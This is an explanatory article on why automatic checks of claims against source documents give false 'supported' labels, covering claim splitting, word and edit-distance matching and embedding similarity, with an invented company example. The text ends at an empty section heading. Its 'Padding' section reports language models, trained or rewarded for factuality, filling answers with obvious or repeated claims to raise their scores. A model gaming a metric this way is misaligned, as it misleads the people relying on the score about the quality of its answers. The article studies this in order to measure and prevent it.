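# How automatic checks against source documents wrongly label claims as supported

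## What a grounding check does and what counts as a wrong "supported" label

A grounding check compares a statement (the claim) with a document, passage or table (the source) and labels the claim supported or unsupported by that source. The program or model that does the comparing is the checker. Developers mostly run these checks on text from language models, which summarise articles, answer questions about company filings and write up experiments. The models' output sometimes contains things that the source does not, which is usually called hallucination.

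Checking claims against sources by hand is slow. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) report in *MiniCheck* that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. Programs do this work instead, but they make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an "unsupported" label on a claim that the source does support, and false support is a "supported" label on a claim that it does not. False support is harder to notice because people tend to recheck only the flagged claims. Both errors affect published figures. For the same model outputs, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports an unsupported rate of about 3% with a lenient checker and roughly 14–18% with a strict one.

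### An example source

Northfield Ltd is an invented company, and the source is one page of its annual report. The page has a sentence and a table.

> Northfield Ltd's 2024 revenue rose 12% to $4.8 billion from $4.3 billion.

| Revenue, $ millions | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,920 | 1,750 |
| Asia | 1,740 | 1,480 |
| Americas | 1,140 | 1,070 |

The regional figures add up to the totals in the sentence (4,800 and 4,300), and 4,800 divided by 4,300 is 1.116, a rise of about 12%. The page contains nothing else.

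### What "supported" means

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines support as being "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. A claim *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would, with some chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In practice, human raters judge whether the source fully supports all the information in the text. Misleading wording, missing context or a change in a small detail is enough for them to answer no.

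The test allows inference. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release month of his album "Wonderwall Music" (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. The Northfield page likewise supports "Asian revenue grew by $260 million in 2024", although the figure 260 does not appear on it. How much outside knowledge a rater may use is less settled. Rashkin and colleagues list a hard case in which the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes and the source gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes). The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim means the theatrical editions.

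Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. One answer that failed the AIS test said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical "Carousel". The year is correct, but the passage that came with the answer, which is about Liverpool football club, names the musical without dating it, so the answer as a whole lacks support. A false claim can also be supported. If Northfield later restates its 2024 revenue as $4.6 billion, the claim that revenue was $4.8 billion becomes false, but the page above still supports it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) warns that when its own checker labels a financial answer "supported", the label means consistent with the retrieved source, whether or not the source is right.

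An audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how the two questions get confused. The auditors reviewed 606 instances of claims that a checker had labeled as refuted by a fixed set of guidelines. Of these, 284 did contradict the guidelines, and 235 were consistent with them, so the checker was wrong. Another 50 were correct according to an outside source, and the guidelines did not directly contradict them. The remaining 37 followed a different version of a guideline. For these last 87, the verdict depends on which document they are checked against.

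A claim can also lack support either because the source contradicts it or because the source contains nothing on the point. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) separates these cases in a benchmark of 3,396 claims about New York court decisions, labelled Supported, Refuted or Not Found. It reports that language models have more trouble spotting missing support than spotting contradiction. Tang and colleagues merge the two cases into "unsupported". The AIS definition also merges them, since "According to *P*" fails in both.

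Studies differ on how to label details that are missing from the source. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) has a separate "neutral" class for reasonable statements that are absent from the original paper. Under a labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), correct details that are missing from the reference are not hallucinations, so the 1945 date passes. Two studies can therefore give the same sentence opposite labels without either checker making an error, and it helps to check each study's definition before comparing their results.

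### From text to label

Most grounding checks go through some version of these steps:

1. Split the text into claims. "Northfield's revenue rose 12% in 2024 and Europe was its largest region" becomes two.
2. Find the evidence for each claim. Here that is the sentence for the rise and the table for the region.
3. Compare the claim with the evidence.
4. Turn the result into a label. Many checkers produce a score between 0 and 1 and give the label "supported" above a threshold, often 0.5.
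5. Combine the labels into a verdict on the whole text, or into a rate.

Step 3 can use three kinds of comparison. Text matching searches the source for the claim's words, phrases or names, or measures how much the two texts overlap. Number comparison extracts the figures from both and tests whether they agree, usually with some allowance for rounding. Methods that compare meaning include entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and language-model judges, which are general models prompted to judge whether the source supports the claim.

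Real systems combine methods of checking. Guo and colleagues' pipeline sorts claims into six types and handles each type differently. For a computed figure such as a gross margin, it picks the formula from 47 templates, fetches the inputs from table cells and redoes the arithmetic, with a tolerance of 0.5%. If the pipeline finds no evidence on a claim, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and counts it towards the hallucination rate. Guo and colleagues rejected passing such claims by default because that would treat missing evidence as agreement.

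Combining labels involves choices that are easy to overlook. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, write the checker as a function *A*(*d*, *c*) that returns 1 if document *d* fully supports claim *c* and 0 if it does not. When the document is too long for the model, they cut it into chunks *d*⁽¹⁾ to *d*⁽ᴷ⁾ and keep the best result:

*A*(*d*, *c*) = max over *k* of *A*(*d*⁽ᵏ⁾, *c*)

If a check compares a claim with each chunk of the source separately and passes it when any chunk supports it, one wrong pass is enough to pass the claim. A claim that draws on two distant chunks can be wrongly rejected, because neither chunk supports it alone. A whole response counts as supported only if every claim in it does. Other studies don't count claims. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, give each of 240 summaries a yes or no, so their percentages are shares of summaries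 and don't directly measure the share of bad claims.

### Four outcomes, and two ways of naming them

Each label is either right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Source supports the claim | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's label: supported | correct pass (share *s*) | false support (share *f*) |
| Checker's label: unsupported | false alarm (share 1 − *s*) | correct flag (share 1 − *f*) |

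The acceptance rate *s* is the share of truly supported claims that the checker labels "supported", and the false support rate *f* is the share of truly unsupported claims that it labels "supported". A good checker has *s* near 1 and *f* near 0. Both rates matter because a checker that labels every claim "supported" has an *s* of 1 but also an *f* of 1.

*JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of language-model judges. In one test, a panel was given the reference text and 600 claims, 300 of them clean and 300 corrupted with added material that the reference did not contain. The panel accepted all the clean claims and 42 of the corrupted ones, so *s* = 1.00 and *f* = 0.14. An earlier version of the analysis gave a false support rate of zero because it used a simulation that filled in the correct labels instead of running the judges.

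The chance that a given "supported" label is wrong differs from *f* because it also depends on how many of the claims are unsupported. In this test, 42 of 342 passes were wrong, about 12%. If only 50 of every 1,000 claims had been unsupported, the same checker would have wrongly passed 7 of them along with the 950 supported claims, so under 1% of its passes would have been wrong.

Checks can also raise false alarms. Li and Liu used a pattern that flags currency amounts, and it flagged 14 of the 40 summaries that an untuned model wrote from real filings containing figures. They attribute this to the model correctly copying genuine amounts from the filings.

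"False positive" can mean opposite errors in different papers. Godbole and Jia treat "supported" as the positive class, so a false positive is an unsupported claim labeled as supported. Papers on hallucination detection often treat hallucination as the positive class, which makes the same error a false negative.

| | "Positive" means supported | "Positive" means hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| False support | false positive | false negative |
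| False alarm | false negative | false positive |
| *s* | true positive rate, recall | true negative rate, specificity |
| *f* | false positive rate | false negative rate, 1 − recall |

Guo and colleagues report that their detector's recall drops to 71.4% on hallucinated values within 5% of the correct ones. Recall here is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. It misses the other 28.6% of these values, so *f* = 0.286. A reader using the other convention would take 71.4% for *s* and conclude that the problem was false alarms.

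Even a single paper can use "false positive" in both senses. Tang and colleagues label supported claims 1, yet they ask for a "low false positive rate" because most statements are correct. That reason only makes sense if false positives are correct statements flagged as errors. Terms like the "false-accept rate" in *JuryProbe* or the "False Entailment Rate" that Demir and Canbaz use are safer because they name the error.

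### Presence and binding

The simplest check, a presence check, looks for a name, phrase or number from the claim anywhere in the source. Finding it doesn't show that the source supports the claim. The Northfield page, for example, contains the figure 1,480, which is Asia's 2023 revenue in millions of dollars. The link between a number or fact and what it is about is its binding. A claim can copy the number exactly and still get the binding wrong, for instance by giving 1,480 as the revenue for a different region or year.

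Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, split binding into entity, concept (the quantity measured), period, unit and scope. They asked language-model agents questions about US company filings and judged the value and the binding of each number separately. When asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, an agent answered 256. A presence check accepts that number because it appears in the filing, but it is the holding of one member firm, and the group held 2,854,645. Other answers had the wrong period, such as a debt figure from Microsoft's first-quarter report instead of the year-end one, or the wrong unit, such as $0.54 million instead of $542.

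On questions about group holdings, about 91% of the agents' numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. Those questions are based on only nine groups and are the hardest in the benchmark. Across all scored numbers, 5.3% to 14.9% had a correct value but a wrong binding, depending on the agent.

Research papers written by AI agents show the same pattern. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in such papers back to the agents' result files. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 did occur in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, such as a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean. The other 6 were not in the files. The sample was not random, and reweighting it lowers the share of misplaced numbers from 89% to 81%.

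A presence check is close to useless against these errors. In the same study it accepted essentially every traceable number and 87–95% of the untraceable ones, so *f* was around 0.9. The problem gets worse with more files, because a large set contains almost any short number somewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues created wrong values by adding 7 in the last decimal place of real ones, and 88% of these still matched something in the files.

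The problem extends beyond numbers. Demir and Canbaz built false claims for their legal benchmark by swapping a person or statute for another from the same court opinion, or by crediting the majority's holding to the dissent. When a person or statute is swapped, every name in the false claim still appears in the source.

The Northfield page supports none of the following five claims, and each can get past at least one common kind of check:

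- "revenue rose 2%"
- "profit rose 12%"
- "Americas revenue was $1,140"
- "Asia's 2024 revenue was $1,750 million"
- "revenue rose to $4.8 billion because of Asian demand"

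## Splitting the text into claims

A grounding check begins by splitting the text into a list of claims. If this step omits or alters a statement, even a perfect checker can't tell whether the sources support the original.

In most current methods, a language model writes the list of claims. This approach goes back to FActScore, a metric that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 for biographies written by language models. It breaks a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, checks each separately against Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that FActScore's extraction step suits only biographies. Later methods have replaced that step. SAFE (2024) added a step that clears up vague references and another that removes irrelevant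 claims. VeriScore (2024) uses the neighbouring sentences when extracting claims, and extracts only those that evidence could settle.

Claimify, a method from Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, runs the work as three separate stages:

1. Selection. A model reads each sentence in context and removes whatever can't be checked, such as opinions.
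2. Disambiguation. The model replaces references like "they" or "next year" with what they refer to, provided that a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence.
3. Decomposition. The model splits what remains into claims that can stand alone.

Splitting the text "Northfield had an impressive 2024. Its revenue rose 12% and Europe was its largest region" should produce the two claims "Northfield's revenue rose 12% in 2024" and "Europe was Northfield's largest region by revenue in 2024".

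### How unsupported statements get lost

Each of these sentences makes a statement that the Northfield page doesn't support, but the checker never gets to see it.

| Text | What the checker receives | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 12% in 2023." | "Northfield's revenue rose 12%." | The wrong year is gone |
| "Asia grew fast, but Europe stayed the largest region. It took in $1,740 million in 2024." | "Asia took in $1,740 million in 2024." | "It" meant Europe |
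| "Revenue rose to $4.8 billion because of Asian demand." | "Northfield's revenue rose to $4.8 billion." | The cause is gone |
| "Profit probably rose as well." | Nothing | A filter removed speculation |

Splitting too little can let an unsupported detail pass as part of a mostly supported claim. For example, a checker may pass "revenue rose 12% to $4.8 billion and profit doubled" because most of it matches the page, even if the part about profit doesn't. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that learns when to split text and rarely splits it. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it produced 1.7 claims per answer. The check accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones, so *f* was about 0.92. The paper's own method produced about 31 claims per answer and caught 50%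 of the unsupported answers, but accepted only 61% of the supported ones. The two set-ups also used different models, so claim size may not explain the whole gap.

One way to catch claims that are only partly supported is to ask the judge how much of the claim the evidence covers. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) accepts a "supported" verdict only if the judge reports that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. Otherwise, it changes the verdict to "not enough information". This check still depends on the judge's own assessment of coverage.

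Splitting claims further isn't always better, however. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) compared three splitting methods with checking the whole claim directly, using short claims that came with their evidence. The direct check did best overall, mainly because splitting caused more false alarms, since one rejected piece was enough to reject the whole claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting brings a significant gain only when each piece gets its own matching evidence. Giving every piece the same evidence often made results worse.

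Dates and conditions are easy to lose when a sentence is split into small claims. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments". An older method, RefChecker, extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the date and the exclusion into separate facts. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to the population figure as qualifiers, and its checker marks which part is wrong.

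The splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in some claim. This prevents omissions, but a qualifier can still end up in a different claim from its number. "Asia's revenue was $1,480 million in 2024" could be split into "Asia's revenue was $1,480 million" and "Northfield had revenue in Asia in 2024". The page supports both claims, but the original sentence is wrong because $1,480 million is the 2023 figure.

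Lost context can also make a claim match the wrong person. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the sentence is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building architect named John Miller appears to support it.

Dropping ambiguous sentences avoids wrong guesses, but it leaves those sentences unchecked. Claimify dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences as ambiguous, depending on the model, including sentences that also had clear parts. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) has a similar rule. Another option is to give the checker more context. The judge in *NewsBench* (2026) receives each claim along with the original question, the full response and its date.

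Extractors also miss claims by accident. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark built from peer reviews, a small model scored 0.707 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while two stronger models scored 0.895 and 0.915. The gap was mostly in recall, meaning that the small model left out claims more than it added wrong ones. *Peerify* used the small model anyway because the stronger ones cost more.

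### Judging an extraction method

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three criteria for extracted claims:

- Entailment: if the text is true, the claims must be true.
- Coverage: the claims should include the checkable information in the text and leave out the rest.
- Decontextualization: a claim should keep enough context to get the right verdict.

They leave out atomicity, the idea that a claim should be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. For example, "California has banned plastic bags" still contains the claim "California exists".

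To measure coverage, they break each sentence into pieces of information and count how many of the checkable pieces appear in the claims. To test decontextualization, they write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. The table shows their results on 396 Copilot answers. DnD, another 2024 method, splits the text and rewrites the claims in a single prompt.

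| Method | Claims tested | Entailed by the text | Checkable pieces covered | Acceptable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore extracts claims that are almost always faithful to the text, but it misses 44% of the checkable information. DnD misses the least, but about one in nine of the claims it extracts doesn't follow from the text, so some of the claims being checked were never in the text.

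The context test also gives a rough estimate of how often claims pass only because their qualifiers were dropped. With Google Search supplying the evidence, 6.5% to 7.4% of claims passed in their short form but failed once the missing context was restored. Some of these may be search failures, since evidence for a longer claim is harder to find. Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify themselves and used a language model for most of the scoring, but they agreed with 97% of the model's coverage labels in a sample they checked by hand.

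### Why the number of claims matters

Suppose one method splits a text into 20 claims and 4 of them are unsupported, so the unsupported-claim rate is 4/20, or 20%. If another method splits each of the 16 supported claims into three and leaves the other 4 whole, the same text has 48 + 4 = 52 claims and the rate falls to 4/52, or 7.7%, even though the checker has made no mistakes.

Splitting the unsupported claims as well doesn't necessarily fix this. If each of them splits into one unsupported piece and two supported ones, 4 of the 60 pieces are unsupported, or 6.7%.

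The number of claims varies widely between methods. In Magomere and colleagues' tests, FActScore produced an average of 22.9 claims per input, while their own method produced 8.1. Human raters found that FActScore's claims overlapped almost everywhere and that some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". The same method can also vary from run to run. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

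Rewriting claims to stand alone also adds repetition. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two competitions there. The sentence contains three pieces of information, but the count rises to four if the claim about each win repeats "played for Corinthians" as context. They therefore count repeated pieces only once, which brought their scores closer to human ones.

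### Padding

A model can exploit the count by adding claims that are sure to pass. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to write biographies full of either obvious statements or repeated ones. These are the shares of supported claims for Mistral-7B, a small open model:

| | Ordinary text | Obvious statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
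| FActScore with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious statements, well above Mistral's ordinary biographies.

Core is a filter between splitting and checking. It uses an entailment model to find pairs of claims in which one follows from the other, and it keeps at most one of each pair. It also gives each claim *c* a weight based on a list *H* of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person":

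*w*(*c*) = min over *h* in *H* of −log *p*(*c* | *h*)

Here *p*(*c* | *h*) is a model's estimate of how likely *c* is, given *h*. An obvious claim has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0. Core selects the set of compatible claims with the greatest total weight and requires a minimum share of them to follow from the text. Only the selected claims count towards the score.

The filter depends on its entailment models, and it can also change the score of ordinary text. With the filter, Mistral's score on medical answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. *DnDScore* (2024) recommends this kind of filtering for claims that a model has rewritten to stand alone, because the rewriting creates many duplicates.

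Models can also learn to pad their answers without being told to. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for the number and share of its claims that were supported. Both rose, partly because the model added true but general statements barely related to the question. When whole answers were compared, it beat the original model only 36.9% of the time. Rewarding relevance alongside the share of supported claims raised the win rate to 54.4%.

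Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long responses, including those from a model with no such training. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points. They treat this drop as an upper bound because human raters agreed with only 55% of the removals.

Other remedies change the score instead of the list of claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that account for the importance of each claim. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures how many of the important facts a response includes, so filling the response with minor facts raises its score less.

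### Claims that pass singly and mislead together

A text can mislead even when the source supports every claim in it. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%.

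Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and had language models write biographies from retrieved pages. Their metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group against that page alone. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
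|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu when annotators check each claim separately, but lower when they group the claims by person. An automatic version of the metric ranked the models the same way, but Llama's score fell less than it did with annotators, from 95.3% to 86.4%, so the automatic version missed much of the mixing of facts about different people.

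The order of events can mislead in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary that presented them in the false order. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, from nearly reversed to slightly shuffled.

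Zheng and colleagues tested whether checkers score the correct summary above the misleading one. Their measure, AUC, is 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect checker. FActScore got 50.45, and the best existing checker, GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary at once, got 64.23. Their own method, DoveScore, also compares the order of events in the summary with the order in the source, and it got 65.25. Stronger models may do better at reading the whole text, but checking each event alone gives no information about order.

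Checking claims separately can also miss a false causal link between them. Chiang and Lee point out that "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan" and "Tokyo has about 14 million people" are both true, but joining them with "because" produces nonsense. Their metric doesn't test for this error. In Magomere and colleagues' method, the model identifies causal and temporal links before it splits a sentence, so that the claims can keep them.

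### What to record

Anyone who builds a check or reports a rate from one should record four choices:

- how large a claim is, with the extraction prompt and the average number of claims per text
- whether dates, units, conditions and hedges stay inside the claim they limit
- what the method excludes, and what score a text gets if it yields no claims
- what share of the checkable statements never received a label

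The way a study scores texts without claims can decide its result. In Amatya and colleagues' study, one model answered most long-form prompts so briefly that VeriScore often found no claims to check. The model's share of supported claims was 10.1% when those answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

Any rate of unsupported statements leaves out the statements that were never labeled. This also applies to the percentages in *NumTrace*, which cover only the numbers it scored. Suppose a text makes 100 checkable statements, the extractor finds 90, and the checker correctly flags the 5 of those that are unsupported. The reported rate is 5/90, or 5.6%. Any number of the 10 missing statements could also be unsupported, so the true rate is between 5% and 15%.

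## Matching wording and names

Once a text has been split into claims, the check that takes the least computation is to look for each claim's wording in the source. Matching programs are fast and give the same answer every time, and most of them need no language model. But they can label false claims as supported, because a false claim often shares nearly all its words with a true one. The methods below are ordered roughly from strictest to loosest.

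### Exact matching

Exact matching requires a string to appear in the source unbroken and unchanged. Claims rarely repeat a source word for word, so developers mostly use exact matching on the quotations a model gives as evidence. It is good at catching invented quotations because a made-up sentence is unlikely to appear in the document by chance.

The words around a match can reverse its meaning. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The auditors found no evidence that Northfield overstated its revenue". The claim "Northfield overstated its revenue" appears word for word in that sentence.

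A genuine quotation may also fail to support its claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well language models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes. Among claims whose quotes passed the exact-match check, a language-model judge rated 36% to 79% as supported on a strict standard and 83% to 100% on a lenient one, depending on which model wrote them. Longer claims tended to be supported less often. For GPT-5.4-mini, the strict figure fell from 77% for claims under 25 words to about 52% for longer ones.

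Exact matching can also reject genuine quotes because of formatting. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collected traits of plants and animals, with a quote for nearly every trait. Of 5.4 million quotes, 90.12% matched the source text exactly. Some of the rest were genuine but failed to match because they contained quotation marks, and the database added a backslash before each one. The 9.88% failure rate therefore overstates the share of invented quotes.

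One solution is to check the quote and its relevance separately. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a program first tests whether each quote appears in the cited passage as one continuous span. It ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks, and it rejects quotes of fewer than two words or eight characters. A language model then judges whether the quotes show that the claim is true or false. It must also confirm that it checked the context and that the quotes cover the whole claim.

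### Normalised text

Most programs clean up, or normalise, both texts before comparing them. They may convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation, or cut words down to their stems so that "increase" and "increased" match. They then compare the resulting tokens (here, words and numbers). This helps them ignore differences in layout and grammar.

Each of these steps can also erase a difference that matters. Removing punctuation turns both "$4.8 billion" and "$48 billion" into "48 billion", so the Northfield page appears to support a revenue figure ten times too high. Lowercasing makes "US" and "us" identical, and a common stemming program reduces "university" and "universe" to the same stem. It is safer to normalise only the differences that cause false alarms in practice, and to leave numbers to a separate parser.

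### Word overlap

A word-overlap check measures what share of the claim's words occur in the source. *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to check answers from language-model agents. A claim *c* passes against a passage *s* if *c* appears in *s* as a string, or if

|*T*(*c*) ∩ *T*(*s*)| / |*T*(*c*)| ≥ 0.5

where *T* is the set of distinct words in a text. If a claim cites several passages, one passing passage is enough.

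Word overlap helps find the part of a document that a claim probably comes from, but it is much less useful for deciding whether that part supports the claim. "Profit rose 12%" has three words, and the Northfield sentence contains two of them, "rose" and "12%". The score is 0.67, so the claim passes. The claim is unsupported because "profit" is missing from the sentence, but the score gives that word no more weight than the other two.

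These checks miss changes in negation for the same reason. If someone copies *n* different words from the source and adds "never", the score is *n*/(*n* + 1). Even with a threshold of 0.9, a negated copy passes once it has nine words from the source. If the claim drops a negation that is in the source, all its words match and the score is 1. Some programs also ignore common words, often including "not", which removes even the small penalty for adding it.

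The table gives scores for four claims against the Northfield sentence, with the text split at spaces. The last column uses pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. A sequence of *n* neighbouring words is called an n-gram.

| Claim | Does the page support it? | Words found | Word pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northfield Ltd's 2024 revenue rose 12%" | Yes | 6 of 6 (1.00) | 5 of 5 (1.00) |
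| "Northfield Ltd's 2024 profit rose 12%" | No | 5 of 6 (0.83) | 3 of 5 (0.60) |
| "Northfield Ltd's 2024 revenue never rose 12%" | No | 6 of 7 (0.86) | 4 of 6 (0.67) |
| "Northfield's sales grew by 12% in 2024" | Yes | 2 of 7 (0.29) | 0 of 6 (0.00) |

Both unsupported claims score far higher than the correct paraphrase in the last row, so no threshold can pass the paraphrase and reject the other two.

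Comparing word pairs helps catch claims that change the order of the source's words. "Asia earned more than Europe" has exactly the same words as "Europe earned more than Asia", so its word overlap is 1, but only two of its four word pairs match. Comparing longer sequences catches more of these changes but also rejects more paraphrases.

Some matching functions ignore extra words. In RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing strings, the function `token_set_ratio` gives the top score of 100 whenever one string contains all the words of the other. In the documentation's example, "fuzzy was a bear" scores 100 against a version that adds "but not a dog". A claim that repeats the whole Northfield sentence and adds "because of Asian demand" also scores 100, although the page gives no cause.

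### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It is also called Levenshtein distance. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − *d*(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Accepting near matches in spelling works well for typing errors, scanning errors and small spelling variations, but it fails when a small spelling difference greatly changes the meaning. "Hypertension" (high blood pressure) becomes "hypotension" (low blood pressure) by changing the "e" to an "o" and deleting the "r". That is two edits in twelve characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.83, and a check with a threshold of 0.8 treats the two words as a match.

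The same mistake lowers the similarity even less in a longer string. "The patient has a history of hypertension" has 41 characters, so the similarity after the swap is still 0.95. The two unsupported Northfield claims in the table also pass at a threshold of 0.8. Compared with the supported claim in the first row, the "profit" version scores 0.82 and the "never" version scores 0.86.

Thresholds vary a lot between systems. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which compares research papers with earlier work, verifies a quote by doubling the number of matching tokens and dividing by the combined token count of the two texts. The quote passes if the result exceeds 0.6. A ten-word quote compared with a ten-word passage scores 0.7 if seven words match, so it can pass with three words wrong. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) looks for invented references by comparing titles character by character, and it requires a score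 of 0.9.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to check whether references written by language models are real. Lowering the threshold rejects fewer genuine titles that contain small errors but lets more invented titles pass.

One automatic check looks up each citation in CrossRef, a register of publications, and compares only the titles. It ignores authors, year and venue because these often differ for harmless reasons, such as a paper appearing first as a preprint. A citation that pairs a real title with the wrong authors can therefore pass.

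### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A check passes a claim if the similarity between its vector and the vector for some part of the source is above a threshold. This method can match "sales grew" with "revenue rose", which the earlier methods can't do without a list of synonyms.

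However, embeddings change very little when an amount in the text changes. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) altered amounts in 12 passages written like US government guidance and compared each altered passage with its original, for a total of 174 pairs. The average similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. When a tax deduction was changed from $22,500 to $72,500, the altered passage still had a similarity of 0.9998 to the original.

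The size of the change made almost no difference. With the first model, the average similarity was 0.9989 both for changes under 1% and for changes over 100%. A check that flags a 0.05 drop in similarity would have caught none of the 174 changes. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would have caught one with the first model and three with the second.

Patil explains this with a bound. Many embedding models make a vector for each token and then average them. If *t* of a passage's *n* tokens change, and no token's vector moves by more than *B*, the average moves by at most

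(*t*/*n*) · *B*

In a passage of 200 tokens, changing one token moves the average by at most *B*/200. This limit doesn't depend on how much a number changes, because the model handles numbers as pieces of text. The proof assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay the same, but in real models they shift a little because each token's vector depends on its context. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

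Embeddings also handle numbers poorly in short sentences, where a number makes up more of the text. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest, at 62%, for numbers like 0.8 and no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers.

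Negation causes errors earlier, when a program uses embeddings to find evidence. Sahoo et al. (2026) describe an "entailment trap" in medical search, in which the search ranks passages that agree with a claim too high and misses passages that refute it. If one study reports that a biomarker is linked to a disease and another finds "no association after adjustment for confounders", the search may return only the first. A checker that reads only the first study will then label the claim supported.

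Embedding checks can perform much better in tests than in use. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) combined embedding similarity with an entailment score and word-level similarity, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinated responses. When the hallucinations were answers taken from other questions, the check raised no false alarms. On 300 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of real model output, it wrongly flagged 88% of the faithful ones. In the terms used earlier, *f* was about 0.05 and *s* was about 0.12.

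On another dataset, which contains subtle errors written by ChatGPT, embedding similarity alone flagged every correct answer, while a language-model judge flagged 7% of them. The judge caught fewer hallucinations (67%), but Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of the correct answers at the same catch rate. A developer who tests a check only on swapped answers would miss this problem.

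### Exact and fuzzy matching on RAGTruth

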